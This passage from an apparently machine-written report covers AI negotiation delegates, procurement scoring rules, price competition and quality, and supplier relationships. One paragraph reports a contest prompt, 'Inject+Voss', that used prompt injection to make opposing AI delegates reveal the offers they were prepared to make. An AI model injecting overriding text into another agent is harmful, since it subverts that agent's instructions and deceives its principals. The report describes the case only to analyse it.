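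The comparison among completed deals may overstate how much warmth reduces a delegate's gains. A warm delegate may have reached agreement in difficult negotiations where neither side had much to gain, which would lower its average. A cold delegate would have walked away from those negotiations, so they would not count in its average.

Dominant delegates claimed more value in the price negotiations and earned more points in contract negotiations that ended in a deal. Vaccaro and colleagues report that dominance had no significant effect on outcomes other than value claiming, so there is no clear sign that it damaged the other side's impression. But they also say that dominant delegates were more likely to reach an impasse. These delegates had longer conversations, and longer conversations were associated with failure to agree.

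So the average dominant delegate got more for its principal without a detectable loss of goodwill. Two of the competition's most successful prompts show how strongly goodwill can depend on the method. One, called "Inject+Voss", used *prompt injection*, sending another AI system text that overrides that system's instructions. It got opposing delegates to reveal the offers they were prepared to make. When they later proposed something worse, it asked how it was supposed to accept that, a question recommended by the negotiation teacher Chris Voss. This delegate was among the best at claiming value, but its ratings from the other side were in the bottom 12% of all delegates.

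The other prompt required its delegate to prepare at length before bargaining by ranking its goals, setting a walk-away price and considering what the other side might want, while keeping this reasoning hidden. This delegate earned the most points of any in the contracts with several issues, and its ratings from the other side were the second highest in the competition. In the multitask model's terms, goodwill and the delegate's own gain were complements for the delegate that prepared, whereas they were substitutes for the one that used injection.

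The competition can't show what happens to goodwill when nobody scores it, because its rankings combined the value claimed with the other side's impression. The injection prompt fell in the rankings because goodwill was measured, but a firm that chose its delegate by savings alone would have had good reason to pick that prompt. The encounters were also one-off, so no delegate had to face an opponent again after annoying it. Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth or dominance at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways.

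### What the experiments could have detected

A delegate can trade quality for price only in an experiment that lets quality vary. The table compares the five experiments on this point.

| Experiment | What differed between negotiations | What the experimenters scored | Could a lower price bring worse goods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | The contestants' prompts | Value claimed, joint value, the other side's impression, number of turns | No; the one item for sale was a given chair |
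| Anthropic, Project Deal | The model, and the style each person chose | Prices, number of deals, fairness, satisfaction | No; each item was what it was |
| Anthropic, Project Swap | The model and the instructions | Match with each person's ranking, negotiating outcomes | The books were fixed, but a person could get an unsuitable one |
| Zhu and colleagues | The model and the buyer's budget | Discount, profit, share of negotiations that ended in a deal | No; the product was set in advance |
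| Liang and Xu | The model, its role, the delay figures | Joint gain and its division, delay, loss-making contracts | No; the contract covered only quantity and payment |

The experiments show no sign that pressure on price made goods worse, but they were very unlikely to detect such an effect, because most of them score price or the division of a joint gain. Those scores suit their purpose, which is to find out whether AI systems can bargain. The remaining measures are the impression left on the other side, ratings of fairness and satisfaction, and the match with people's own rankings. Project Swap's ranking measure is the most useful of these for testing a delegate, because people ranked the books themselves and their rankings don't depend on what the delegate was told to pursue.

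Project Deal comes closest to a test of crowding out, since it has both aggressive instructions and ratings from the people affected. The employee who didn't want to seem like a haggler cared about an unmeasured term, his standing with his colleagues. Anthropic's article compares fairness and satisfaction by model but not by bargaining style. Comparing them by style would take little work and would show whether people on the other side of an aggressive delegate felt worse treated. But people chose their own styles, so other differences between them could affect the results.

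### A test that separates the causes

A more direct experiment could use the pump seal example. A delegate would buy seals from a simulated seller whose costs follow the example's formula and who always ships the agreed grade. The experimenters would vary the delegate's objective and whether its prompt states that each grade is worth 8 to the buyer.

| | Prompt gives the value of durability | Prompt leaves it out |
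|---|---|---|
| Objective: the buyer's largest net gain | Any loss is due to bad bargaining | Any further loss is due to missing information |
| Objective: the lowest price | Any further loss is due to crowding out | The likely result of a careless instruction |

A competent delegate given the full objective and the value of durability should buy grade 2 at 19, for a net gain of 17. If it gains only 15, the shortfall of 2 measures how badly it bargains. Removing the value of durability from the prompt then shows how much is lost to missing information. Keeping that value in the prompt but changing the objective to price shows how much is lost to crowding out, because this delegate buys a worse seal even though it was told what durability is worth.

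The grade chosen under the price-only objective would also show how much weight the delegate gives durability when its instructions omit it. At the going price, a delegate that gives durability a share *w* of its true value buys grade 2*w*. An average grade of 1.2 would imply a *w* of 0.6, and the buyer would lose only 1.28 of the 17. The experimenters could then write different values of *w* into the objective and check whether the grade rises as the formula predicts. They should test phrases such as "bargain hard" separately, since those may change the delegate's tone without changing the weights.

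With a second seller, who starts with a margin above 9 on grade 2 seals, a price-only delegate would still crowd out durability, but its pressure on price would leave the buyer better off than before.

The experimenters should run every condition with a weaker and a stronger model. In Project Deal, the stronger model got its principal a better result. With a price-only objective and a seller with no margin to spare, the calculation predicts that the stronger model will get the buyer a worse result, because a perfect price minimizer does worse for the buyer than a delegate that picks at random among grades 0 to 3. If stronger models did worse for the buyer under the price-only objective and better under the full one, bad bargaining could not explain the worse results.

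Such an experiment would be small. If the chosen grade typically varied by about one grade between negotiations, an experiment with about 63 negotiations in each condition would usually detect a difference of half a grade. The experimenters would also need to vary the wording and the goods, because hundreds of repetitions of one prompt are weak evidence about other prompts. They wouldn't need an AI system to rate the results, since they could calculate the buyer's net gain exactly from the formula.

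Testing the effect of training would take more work. The experimenters would have to train one copy of a model on practice negotiations that reward a low price and another on negotiations that reward the buyer's net gain. They would then give both copies the same instruction to serve the buyer fully and tell them the value of durability. If the copy trained on price still bought lower grades than the other copy, its training would be making it neglect durability despite the instructions.

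## What happened to quality when human buyers chose on price?

Most experiments with AI delegates fixed the quality of the goods in advance. Human buyers have been choosing suppliers on price for much longer, and their suppliers could deliver worse work. A public authority that has to accept the lowest bid is in nearly the same position as a delegate whose objective contains only the price. Public buying in the European Union came to about €2.5 trillion in 2025, or around 15% of the EU's economic output, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU proposes simpler public tender rules, ‘Buy European’ criteria* (2026).

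The standard procedure is a *first-price auction*. Suppliers submit sealed bids, the lowest bid wins, and the buyer pays that price.

### How a low bid becomes a bad purchase

Choosing on price can select the wrong supplier. Suppose two suppliers of pump seals look the same to the buyer, but one can make only grade 0 seals, which cost 10 to make and are worth 20 to the buyer, and the other only grade 2 seals, which cost 18 and are worth 36. If they undercut each other, the grade 2 supplier drops out at 18, and the buyer pays 18 for a grade 0 seal and gains 2. If the buyer instead picked a supplier at random and made a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 18, either would accept, and the buyer would gain 10 on average. Manelli and Vincent (1995) prove in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms* that, more generally, when better goods cost more to make and are worth much more to the buyer, making offers to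 one supplier after another can beat any auction.

A good supplier may also do bad work after winning. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, use the example of private prisons. A contract can specify the number of cells and meals, but it can't easily specify how carefully guards should use force. A contractor on a fixed price keeps whatever it saves by hiring cheaper guards or training them less, and it bears none of the harm that the contract leaves out. A public manager keeps little of any saving, so has less reason to cut costs. Private contractors in the model also have more reason to look for improvements, so private provision isn't always worse, but it is when cost cuts do a lot of damage that the contract can't prevent.

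In this model, a contractor's temptation to skimp doesn't depend on how hard the buyer bargained. The contractor keeps every dollar it saves whether the price is low or generous, so paying more doesn't by itself buy better work.

Other bidders don't expect to keep to their price. *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2013) describes firms that differ in how much they would lose by abandoning a job. A firm with little to lose can bid below its likely costs and, if the work turns out to be expensive, threaten to walk away unless the authority pays more. More reliable firms have to cut their own bids to compete.

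### Road works in Turin

Decarolis measured this last problem in northern Italy. Until 2003, Italian authorities had to award most road works through *average-bid auctions*. Firms offered a discount on the authority's maximum price, and a formula eliminated the largest discounts and picked a winner near the middle. The formula was meant to exclude reckless bids, but it also made collusion easy. After a large cartel case, the city of Turin switched to first-price auctions in January 2003, and the county of Turin followed two months later. The central government challenged the change in court, which stopped other authorities from copying it, so Decarolis could compare Turin with similar places that kept the old system.

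| Effect of the switch | City of Turin | County of Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, as a share of the maximum price | 12 to 14 points larger | About 8 points larger |
| Cost overrun, as a share of the maximum price | 4 to 7 points larger | About a third of the city's effect, not significant |
| Delay, as a share of the agreed duration | 19 to 39 points longer | About a third of the city's effect, not significant |
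| Days between opening the bids and naming a winner | 24 to 34 more | 35 to 59 more |

On Decarolis's central estimates, the switch cut the winning bid for a six-month job in the city with a maximum price of €1 million by €130,000, but extra payments offset €60,000 of that, and the job finished about seven weeks later. An official who reported only the winning bids would have claimed almost double the real saving of €70,000. The abstract gives the lost share as "at least half" of the savings, but the estimates in the paper imply between a third and a half.

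The county seems to have done better because it checked bids more carefully. Before an authority accepts a very low bid, its engineers can ask the firm to justify its prices. In later Italian first-price auctions, authorities rejected the lowest bid about 10% of the time. Decarolis estimates that even the largest increase in checking would have cost about €19,000 in engineers' time, compared with a net saving of €80,000 to €100,000 per contract. But careful checking also discourages low bids, which may be why the county's discount rose less. The county also had reason to be strict because road maintenance was one of its few main duties and it had less money to cover overruns.

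Decarolis's evidence on price is stronger than his evidence on performance. When he allowed for separate time trends or differences in tax collection, the larger discounts remained, but none of the effects on overruns and delays stayed significant at the 5% level. He also had no direct measure of quality, so a road finished on time and on budget would count as a success even if it cracked after three winters.

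Turin is also weak evidence against price competition itself. Even after the overruns, the final cost fell by about 8% of the maximum price. The old system was wasteful because its formula favored the middle bid and often passed over the most efficient builder. In *Comparing public procurement auctions* (2018), Decarolis estimates that average-bid auctions lose at least 11% to 41% in efficiency compared with first-price auctions.

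Between 2008 and 2011, Italy forced more authorities to use first-price auctions. Among those that had never chosen first-price auctions for such contracts, the average winning discount rose from 16% to 36%. The government then reversed the policy. Milan complained that the procedure was delaying construction for the 2015 World Expo. Small authorities, which need an engineer to assess low bids even if they hold only two auctions a year, said they didn't have the staff to check bids properly.

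Decarolis cites two American studies that also found worse contract performance when buyers relied more on competition. Cameron (2000) examined 93 long-term electricity contracts and found that awarding them by first-price auction rather than negotiation raised the probability of a breach by 50%. Ashenfelter and colleagues (1997) studied 378 construction contracts in New York and found worse overruns and delays under a policy that replaced general contractors with competition among many smaller firms.

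### Buyers who could choose, and a market that ran short

Private firms can choose how they buy, and many avoid auctions. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, examined private building contracts in Northern California between 1995 and 2000. Buyers used negotiation for almost half of the non-residential projects. The results suggest that auctions do badly when a project is complex, its design is incomplete or few firms can bid. Sealed bidding also gives builders no chance to tell the owner about mistakes in the plans. Because the study covers buyers' choices, it shows what experienced buyers expected from auctions but not how the buildings turned out. Some of those buyers may also have been protecting a working relationship. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* warns that rules against official discretion can prevent such relationships.

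Across the generic drug market, hospitals and wholesalers choose mostly on price because competing versions of a drug are legally the same product. They can't see whether a factory is well maintained. In *Drug Shortages* (2019), the US Food and Drug Administration examined 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017 and found that 62% did so after a manufacturing or quality problem. The agency concluded that the market gave manufacturers too little reward for reliable production and proposed rating factories so that buyers could pay more for the dependable ones.

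The pills and vials were usually fine until the factory had to stop production. Buyers had traded away reliability of supply, which isn't listed on invoices and which each buyer could ignore as long as another factory kept running. However, the agency's analysis doesn't isolate the effect of price. Low-priced drugs also tend to be old, and many of the drugs in shortage were sterile injections, which are hard to make regardless of their price.

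### Putting quality into the score

A buyer who cares about more than price can publish a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a bid's price and other attributes into one number. Suppliers then choose the quality and price they offer, and the highest score wins. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, worked out how such a formula should treat quality.

Adding a second supplier to the pump-seal example shows his result. The original supplier can make grade *q* for 10 + 2*q*², while a rival that is worse at durability can make it for 10 + 4*q*². The buyer announces the score 8*wq* − *p*, where *p* is the price and *w* is again the share of durability's value that counts. The better supplier wins, but it must match the best score its rival could offer without losing money. Its profit therefore depends on how far ahead of the rival it is, whereas earlier the seller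 always kept a margin of 1.

Each supplier offers the grade that adds most to its score after costs. For the better supplier that is 2*w*, and for the rival it is *w*. The rival's best score, with its price at cost, is

8*w* × *w* − (10 + 4*w*²) = 4*w*² − 10

The winner offers grade 2*w*, which scores 16*w*² − *p*. To match the rival it can charge

*p* = 10 + 12*w*²

Its cost is 10 + 8*w*², so it makes a profit of 4*w*². The seal is worth 20 + 16*w*, which leaves

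buyer's net gain = 10 + 16*w* − 12*w*²

| Share of quality scored, *w* | Grade | Price | Winner's profit | Buyer's net gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest price) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 11.33 | 0.44 | 14 | 14.44 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 15.33 | 1.78 | 15.33 | 17.11 |
| 1 (true value) | 2 | 22 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| 4/3 | 2.67 | 31.33 | 7.11 | 10 | 17.11 |

The buyer does best at *w* = 2/3, below durability's true weight of 1. At the true weight, the buyer gets the ideal grade but pays 22 for a seal that costs 18 to make. The rival can't compete on durability, so the more the score rewards it, the more the better supplier can charge. Lowering *w* from 1 to 0.9 reduces the joint gain by only 0.08, because the grade is still close to ideal, but cuts the winner's profit by 0.76, so the buyer ends up 0.68 better off.

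Che proved in general that when suppliers know their own costs and the buyer doesn't, the buyer does best by publishing a weight on quality below its true one, because the lower weight limits the winner's profit. This reason is unrelated to measurement, since the buyer in this example can see the grade perfectly.

How far the best weight falls below the true one depends on the competition. If the rival were equally good at durability, the winner would have no advantage to charge for, and the best weight would be the true one. If the rival could offer nothing above grade 0, the best weight would be one half. A buyer who doesn't know the suppliers' costs can't calculate the best weight exactly, but in this example any weight from 1/3 to 1 leaves the buyer with at least 14, compared with 10 from choosing the lowest price.

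The rule also has to be binding. At *w* = 2/3 the winner delivers grade 1.33. After the auction, the buyer and winner could both gain by moving to grade 2, which would add 5.33 to the seal's value and 4.44 to its cost. A supplier that expects this renegotiation will bid differently, and the buyer loses the benefit of announcing a low weight. Che shows that a buyer who can't commit to a rule can credibly announce only a score that matches its true preferences.

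Real suppliers differ in more than one way. One may have cheap labor and another a better furnace. Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of Scoring Auctions*, show that when the score is some function of quality minus the price, one number summarizes each supplier's costs for bidding: the best score it could offer at cost. For the two seal makers, those numbers are 8*w*² − 10 and 4*w*² − 10. They also show that a scoring auction beats a lowest-price auction with a minimum quality standard.

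With the same two suppliers, a minimum of grade 1 costs the rival 14 to meet, so the better supplier wins at a price of 14 and the buyer gains 14. No other minimum gives the buyer more. The buyer gains 10 with no minimum and 15.33 with the best score, so a minimum of grade 1 achieves three quarters of the improvement and is much easier to write. Raising the minimum to the ideal grade, 2, cancels that improvement, because the rival's cost rises to 26, the winner charges 26, and the buyer again gains 10.

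### Scoring time and past performance

Highway departments have used a scoring rule of this kind to speed up road works. Each bidder names a price and a number of days. The department multiplies the days by a daily cost to drivers, adds the price, and chooses the lowest total. With a daily cost of $10,000, a bid of $5 million and 100 days totals $6 million and beats a bid of $4.8 million and 130 days, which totals $6.1 million. In *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, Bajari and Lewis (2011) compared similar California contracts from 2003 to 2008 with and without time in the score. Those with time in the score finished 30% to 40% faster, and the gain to drivers exceeded the extra cost to the state.

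Completion time is easy to score because anyone can count the days, the department can charge for late completion, and traffic studies give a rough value for an hour of a driver's time. The durability of the road surface is harder to score because the department has no comparable way to measure it, charge for shortfalls, or put a value on it.

A buyer can still bring such attributes into the score by inspecting finished work and counting the results toward the next award. Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, studied a buyer that moved from price-only auctions to a score combining price with suppliers' records. Compliance with safety and quality standards rose from 25% to 90% of the items that auditors checked. Compliance improved for every supplier and every type of item, and the improvement lasted and cost the buyer almost nothing.

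Auditors checked all of these items, so the results on them alone can't show whether suppliers cut back elsewhere. But the quality of the buyer's own output also rose, which would be surprising if suppliers had just cut back on things the auditors didn't check. Suppliers initially met only 25% of the standards, so they likely had some cheap improvements available, which probably helps explain the low cost.

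### How bidders game a score

Suppliers sometimes exploit the gap between what a buyer scores and what it later pays. A similar gap arises when the US Forest Service sells timber. Firms bid a price per unit for each species, and the agency ranks the bids using its own estimate of the quantity of each. The winner pays for what it actually cuts. Suppose the agency estimates 50 units of fir and 50 of pine, but a firm's own survey finds 40 and 60. A bid of 10 for each species scores 1,000, and the firm would pay 1,000. A bid of 18 for fir and 5 for pine scores 1,150, but the firm would pay only 1,020. *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions* (Athey and Levin, 2001) found that bidders skewed their bids this way.

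Some scoring formulas let a losing bid change who wins. Many buyers award price points in proportion to the lowest bid, for example 50 × lowest price ÷ own price. Suppose Firm A bids 100 and earns 30 points for quality, while Firm B bids 130 and earns 40. A wins by 80 points to 78.5. Now a third firm bids 60 for work so poor that it earns only 5 quality points. It loses with a score of 55, but its low price reduces the other firms' price points, and B now beats A by 63.1 to 60. Firm B would therefore have a good reason to arrange that bid. The score for the pump seals doesn't have this flaw, because it fixes in advance how much money a grade is worth, so a third bid can't change how the other two compare.

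If the buyer never tests the seals, the simplest way for a supplier to cheat is to bid grade 2 and ship grade 0. Both suppliers can do this at the same low cost, so the score no longer identifies which one is better at making durable seals. Scoring auctions work as Che describes only for attributes that the buyer can check and enforce.

### What European law allows

The current EU directive, from 2014, tells public buyers to choose the "most economically advantageous" tender but lets them identify it by price alone, unless their member state forbids that. According to ECOS's *Public procurement to focus on long-term value, instead of short-term price tag* (2026), more than 60% of public contracts have gone to the cheapest offer under these rules. ECOS is an environmental group that campaigns for change, and the figure doesn't show how many of those purchases were poor ones. Some of them will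 have been for goods like road salt, whose quality varies little.

In 2025, a European Parliament committee asked for quality to carry more weight in public tenders (European Parliament, *Public tenders should look at more than just cheapest price, MEPs say*). On 9 September 2026, the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act to replace the three existing directives. Quality would normally carry at least 30% of the weight in an award, and at least 50% for labor-intensive contracts, according to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. A buyer could still choose on price alone where specifications or contract conditions secure the quality. National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act* calls this "comply or explain".

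The exception fits the pump seal case, where a minimum grade recovered most of the benefit of a score. But this approach depends on someone writing the right minimum.

A 30% weight also doesn't guarantee quality 30% of the influence, because influence depends on how much the marks differ between bids. Suppose quality carries 30 points and price 70, and the evaluators, who don't want to defend a harsh mark in court, give every bidder between 27 and 30 for quality. If the price points range from 45 to 70, price will decide nearly every award. The proposal leaves the choice of criteria to the buyer, and the environmental group Bellona objects in *The Commission Moves Away from Lowest Price, But What Counts as ‘Quality’?* (2026) that the proposal defines quality too loosely.

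The minimum may change before it becomes law. Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026) reports that the board reviewing the Commission's drafts gave a negative opinion in April 2026 and a positive one, with reservations, in June. The law firm expects the minimum to have little effect on large purchases, which usually score quality already, and more on small ones. The EU institutions aim to finish negotiating by the end of 2027, but according to Legal 500's *Public Procurement Act* (2026), the Parliament has not yet appointed its lead negotiator.

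### Giving an AI buyer a score

Most of the theory of scoring carries over to an AI delegate, because the theory depends on the suppliers' costs and not on the buyer's staff. A firm can give its delegate the formula 8*wq* − *p* in one line. The delegate will apply it to the thousandth bid as it did to the first, and has no reason to give everyone 27 points out of 30 to avoid an argument. Software may also keep to an announced rule more easily, provided that its owner doesn't ask for grade 2 afterwards.

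The case for a weight below the true one carries over only when several suppliers compete and the winner's profit rises with the weight on quality. When the seller's margin stays at 1 at every grade, as in the original example, the best weight is still 1. The calculation also assumes that suppliers bid shrewdly, which AI sellers may not do. In the benchmark *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the best model earned less than a third of the profit available to a seller that knew every customer's preferences.

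Scoring a delegate on deal terms doesn't supply the people who check bids and work in a public tender. In Turin, engineers questioned suspicious bids, and the authority that seems to have questioned them more had smaller overruns. The buyer that Andreyanov and colleagues studied had auditors who inspected the work. A delegate can read a supplier's cost breakdown quickly, but someone still has to visit the site or test the seal and get the result to the delegate before the next purchase.

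However well the buyer chooses *w*, suppliers still have a reason to cut attributes that the score leaves out. Suppose both seal makers have been sending a technician on Sundays when a pump fails. The service costs the supplier 3 per seal and is worth 5 to the buyer, but it isn't part of the score. Each supplier can improve its score by dropping the service and cutting its price by 3, which puts a supplier that keeps the service at a disadvantage. Both drop it, and the buyer saves 3 per seal but loses a service worth 5, for a net loss of 2.

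In a sealed-bid auction, suppliers have to find such savings themselves. A negotiating delegate can look for them too, by asking each supplier what it could leave out for a lower price.

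## What does hard bargaining on each deal do to long-term supplier relationships?

A supplier that voluntarily sends a technician on Sundays usually hopes for something later, such as next year's order. This kind of understanding is called a *relational contract*. No court would enforce it, but both sides keep it because they value their future dealings. An AI delegate that bargains too hard may leave the supplier with little reason to care about the next order.

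### How firms manage without the contract

Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, drew on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers, mostly at manufacturers with plants in Wisconsin. All ten purchasing agents he asked expected to be able to cancel an order if they paid for major expenses such as scrapped steel, although by law they would also owe the seller's lost profit. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept this. One large packaging manufacturer checked its orders from four different years and found that in 60% to 75% of them it had failed to agree on terms with the customer or had formed no contract. None of the purchasing agents or sales managers had taken a contract dispute through a trial.

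People kept their word partly because they wanted to do business again. Sellers got few repeat orders from unhappy customers, and purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers at trade meetings and country clubs. Some buyers sent report cards to a supplier's top management. Sellers could retaliate too. During the shortages after the Second World War, they rationed their goods, so a buyer needed some goodwill to get decent treatment. Macaulay also found that suppliers learned which buyers were unusually demanding and gave those buyers only what they had to.

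Macaulay called the study preliminary and warned that how he chose his interviewees could have biased it considerably. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business Re-examined* (Braham, 2000) critically reviewed the claim that business dealings are mainly non-contractual. Macaulay later answered, in Indisputably's *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, that many studies of manufacturers and their suppliers had largely supported his article.

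Kay, in *Think before you tear up an unwritten contract*, credits relational contracting to Ian Macneil, an American law professor who set it out in a 1974 article. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that lawyers and economists use the term differently. Lawyers include guilt, shame and the obligations that custom adds to a written agreement. Economists have mostly modelled the loss of future business, either with the same partner or with others who hear what happened. The economists' version is easier to apply to software because it only requires someone to count the future business.

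### When honesty pays

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, model a buyer and a supplier who can both see the quality of a good but can't prove it to a court. The buyer promises a bonus for high quality. If either side breaks its word, the other never trusts it again, and from then on they deal only on the terms they can get without trust. Neither side breaks its word as long as

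total gain from breaking promises today ≤ (1/*r*) × (joint gain per period with trust − joint gain per period without it)

Here *r* is the interest rate per period. The left side adds up what each party could gain by cheating, and the right side is the present value of what they would lose together.

Future profit is worth less today because of interest and because the next order may never come. The *discount factor*, δ, accounts for both and is the value today of one unit of profit on the next order. If interest is negligible and there is a 10% chance that the buyer never orders again, δ is 0.9. The 1/*r* in the condition becomes δ/(1 − δ) when written with δ.

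Suppose no court can verify the grade of a pump seal. The buyer orders grade 2 and pays in full on delivery, so only the seller has a promise to break. A grade 2 seal costs 18 to make and a grade 0 seal costs 10, so a seller who ships grade 0 instead saves 8. The buyer discovers this before the next order and never comes back. An honest seller earns a margin of *m* on every later order, which is worth δ*m* + δ²*m* + … today, or δ*m*/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays if

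δ*m*/(1 − δ) ≥ 8

which is the same as δ ≥ 8/(8 + *m*).

| Seller's margin, *m* | Price of a grade 2 seal | Lowest δ if the buyer finds out before the next order | Lowest δ if finding out takes four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 19 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 18.50 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The last column accounts for the time seals take to leak. If a seller can ship four bad orders before the buyer notices, it has more to gain from cheating, so δ⁴ rather than δ must be at least 8/(8 + *m*).

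A delegate that cuts the seller's margin removes the seller's incentive not to cheat. At δ = 0.9, a margin of 1 makes the seller's future business worth 9, which is more than the 8 it could save by cheating. If the delegate gets the price down from 19 to 18.50, the future business is worth only 4.50, so the seller ships grade 0. The buyer saves 0.50 on the price but receives a seal worth 20 instead of 36, so its net gain falls from 17 to 1.50. Ordering grade 0 openly at 11 would have given it a net gain of 9.

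The smallest margin that keeps the seller honest is 8(1 − δ)/δ, which is 0.89 at δ = 0.9 and 2 at δ = 0.8. This margin is the *quality premium*, an idea that goes back to Klein and Leffler (1981), whom Baker and colleagues cite for an early analysis of repeated dealings between firms. The premium looks like waste to anyone who sees only the invoice, because the seller would agree to supply "grade 2" seals for less. A delegate that counts only the price would rank an offer of 18.50 first, while a buyer who understands the premium would treat it as a warning.

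Reopening every order to competition, which is meant to push the margin down, also raises the premium needed to keep a supplier honest. If the delegate asks two equally good suppliers to bid each time, each can expect to win half of the future orders. With half as much future business to lose, a supplier needs twice the margin to stay honest, 1.78 instead of 0.89 at δ = 0.9.

A buyer can also deter cheating without giving the seller a large margin, by paying part of the price late. Suppose it pays 11 on delivery and promises another 8 once the seals have proved durable. A seller who ships grade 0 saves 8 in costs but loses the bonus of 8, so it gains nothing by cheating, even though its margin is only 1. The buyer, however, could now break its promise. Refusing the bonus saves it 8 today but reduces its net gain from 17 to 9 on every later order, so it pays if δ is at least 0.5. Levin (2003)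 showed that in many settings this kind of bonus, a fixed sum for results above a cut-off, is the best a relational contract can do.

So a low margin doesn't have to mean bad seals if the seller trusts the buyer to pay the bonus. That trust depends on how well the buyer could manage without the seller. Suppose a rival starts selling a grade 1 seal for 13, and anyone can check its grade on delivery. The buyer can now net 15 without trusting anyone, so breaking its promise costs it only 2 per order instead of 8, and it needs a δ of at least 0.8 to keep its word. A buyer with a δ of 0.7 loses the arrangement that gave it 17 and ends up with 15. Baker and colleagues show that even a mediocre fallback can prevent a better relational contract in this way.

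An AI delegate that can contact a thousand suppliers overnight improves its principal's fallback, but it also gives suppliers less reason to believe the principal's promises. Macaulay noted that the cost and delay of changing suppliers gave sellers some protection against a buyer. Automated searches would remove some of that protection by reducing the cost and delay.

### Why a delegate can treat every deal as the last

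Suppose a delegate's score for each deal is the amount it gets off the price. Cutting the seller's margin from 1 to 0.50 adds 0.50 to the score. When the seals leak months later, no deal's score includes the cost. The delegate behaves as if δ were zero, so that profit and loss on later orders are worth nothing today. Its principal may plan to buy seals for the next twenty years, but that patience doesn't affect the delegate's choices unless someone builds it into the objective.

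Giving all the later orders to the same delegate doesn't solve this, because it still tries to do as well as possible on each deal separately. Even if it remembered the last deal perfectly, it would use that memory to get a lower price in this one. Training can create the same tendency if each practice negotiation starts afresh and earns its own reward, because the model never has to deal again with a supplier it bargained hard with.

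Extending the score to cover several orders would solve only part of the problem. A delegate scored on the total price of ten orders would have a reason not to provoke a supplier who could charge more later. But it would have no reason to pay the bonus of 8 for durable seals, because paying it ten times would add 80 to the total price and leaks would not affect the score. The objective has to include both the later orders and the durability of the seals to protect the relationship that the principal wants.

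Human buyers who earn bonuses for savings also have a reason to squeeze suppliers, but they usually have other things to lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a worker who each get a reward for every box they move across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. The worker walks around it because she might have to pay for it, lose her job, get a bad reputation or feel guilty. The salespeople and purchasing agents in Macaulay's study had sometimes dealt with each other for five to 25 years. A buyer in that position has to keep dealing with the salesperson she squeezed, even if her bonus depends only on savings.

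A language model may have picked up some of the same habits from human writing, and warm delegates left a better impression in the MIT competition. But a friendly tone doesn't change the seller's margin. If a delegate politely settles on 18.50, the seller's future business is worth 4.50, the same as after a rude negotiation that ends at the same price.

A delegate that ignores the future will also break its principal's promises more often. In the model of Baker and colleagues, a buyer who deals with an independent supplier is tempted to break an agreement when it could get the good for less in a new negotiation. Agreements are therefore harder to keep when market prices vary widely. A human buyer with 200 suppliers will miss many of these opportunities or decide that they aren't worth a quarrel. Software can check every agreed price against the market each morning and ask for a reduction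 whenever the market price is lower.

The payments that two parties can credibly promise each other depend on what their relationship is worth, and Halac (2012) studies what happens when they don't both know that value. Suppliers can't see how the delegate is scored, so a patient principal with a well-designed delegate may look the same to them as one whose delegate considers only today's price. If suppliers assume the worst, they will withhold extra help, such as Sunday visits, from both.

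### General Motors, Toyota and their suppliers

The car industry offers a long-running comparison between two ways of buying parts. In *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, Helper and Henderson (2014) ask why General Motors' share of the US market fell from 46% in 1980 to 20% in 2009, the year it went bankrupt. The parts it bought made up 70% of its costs and direct labor only 10%, which casts doubt on the usual explanation, the cost of health care and pensions for its workers.

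In the 1970s and early 1980s, General Motors treated its suppliers as interchangeable, writing careful specifications and buying on the open market. Toyota solved problems jointly with its suppliers, which required both sides to do things that no contract could fully describe in advance. Helper and Henderson argue that relational contracts made this possible, and that General Motors' history and structure made it very hard for the company to sustain such contracts.

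Helper and Henderson's most useful evidence comes from a study by Dyer and Hatch (2006) of American suppliers that sold to both Toyota and US car makers. Between 1990 and 1996, the average supplier cut its defects by 50% for Toyota but by only 26% for its largest US customer. Because the suppliers were the same, Toyota's advantage can't have come simply from choosing better ones. Other studies that Helper and Henderson cite found that parts from Japanese suppliers had about a tenth of the defects of parts from American ones, and that suppliers accounted for a third of the Japanese car makers' advantage in the engineering time needed to develop a car.

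These comparisons don't isolate the effect of hard bargaining. Toyota worked with its suppliers on problems, so the extra fall in defects may owe more to that work than to the suppliers' hopes of future orders. The largest US customer also wasn't always General Motors. Organizations and Markets' *Relational Contracts and the Decline of General Motors* (2014) notes that it isn't obvious that General Motors was bad at the same things Toyota was good at. Helper and Henderson themselves attribute the decline partly to managers who were used to weak competition and spent years denying that Japanese cars were better.

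The case also suggests that good relationships don't require loose standards. Toyota specified its own assembly work in more detail than General Motors did, down to which hand a worker should use to pick up a bolt. Unlike General Motors, it also expected workers to notice problems and suggest improvements, which nobody could specify. A firm can likewise measure a supplier's price and punctuality closely and still keep unwritten promises.

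General Motors found those promises hard to build. From 1984 it ran a California factory jointly with Toyota, where former General Motors workers reached nearly the quality and productivity of Toyota's plants in Japan. A General Motors vice-president then ordered a manager to photograph every inch of the factory and make another plant look the same. The manager could copy the equipment, but not the trust between the union and the management. The company needed more than two decades to imitate Toyota's practices consistently. This suggests that firms should be careful with delegates that use up a relationship to save money, because the damage from a few months of savings could take many years to repair.

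### Does the impression from one negotiation last?

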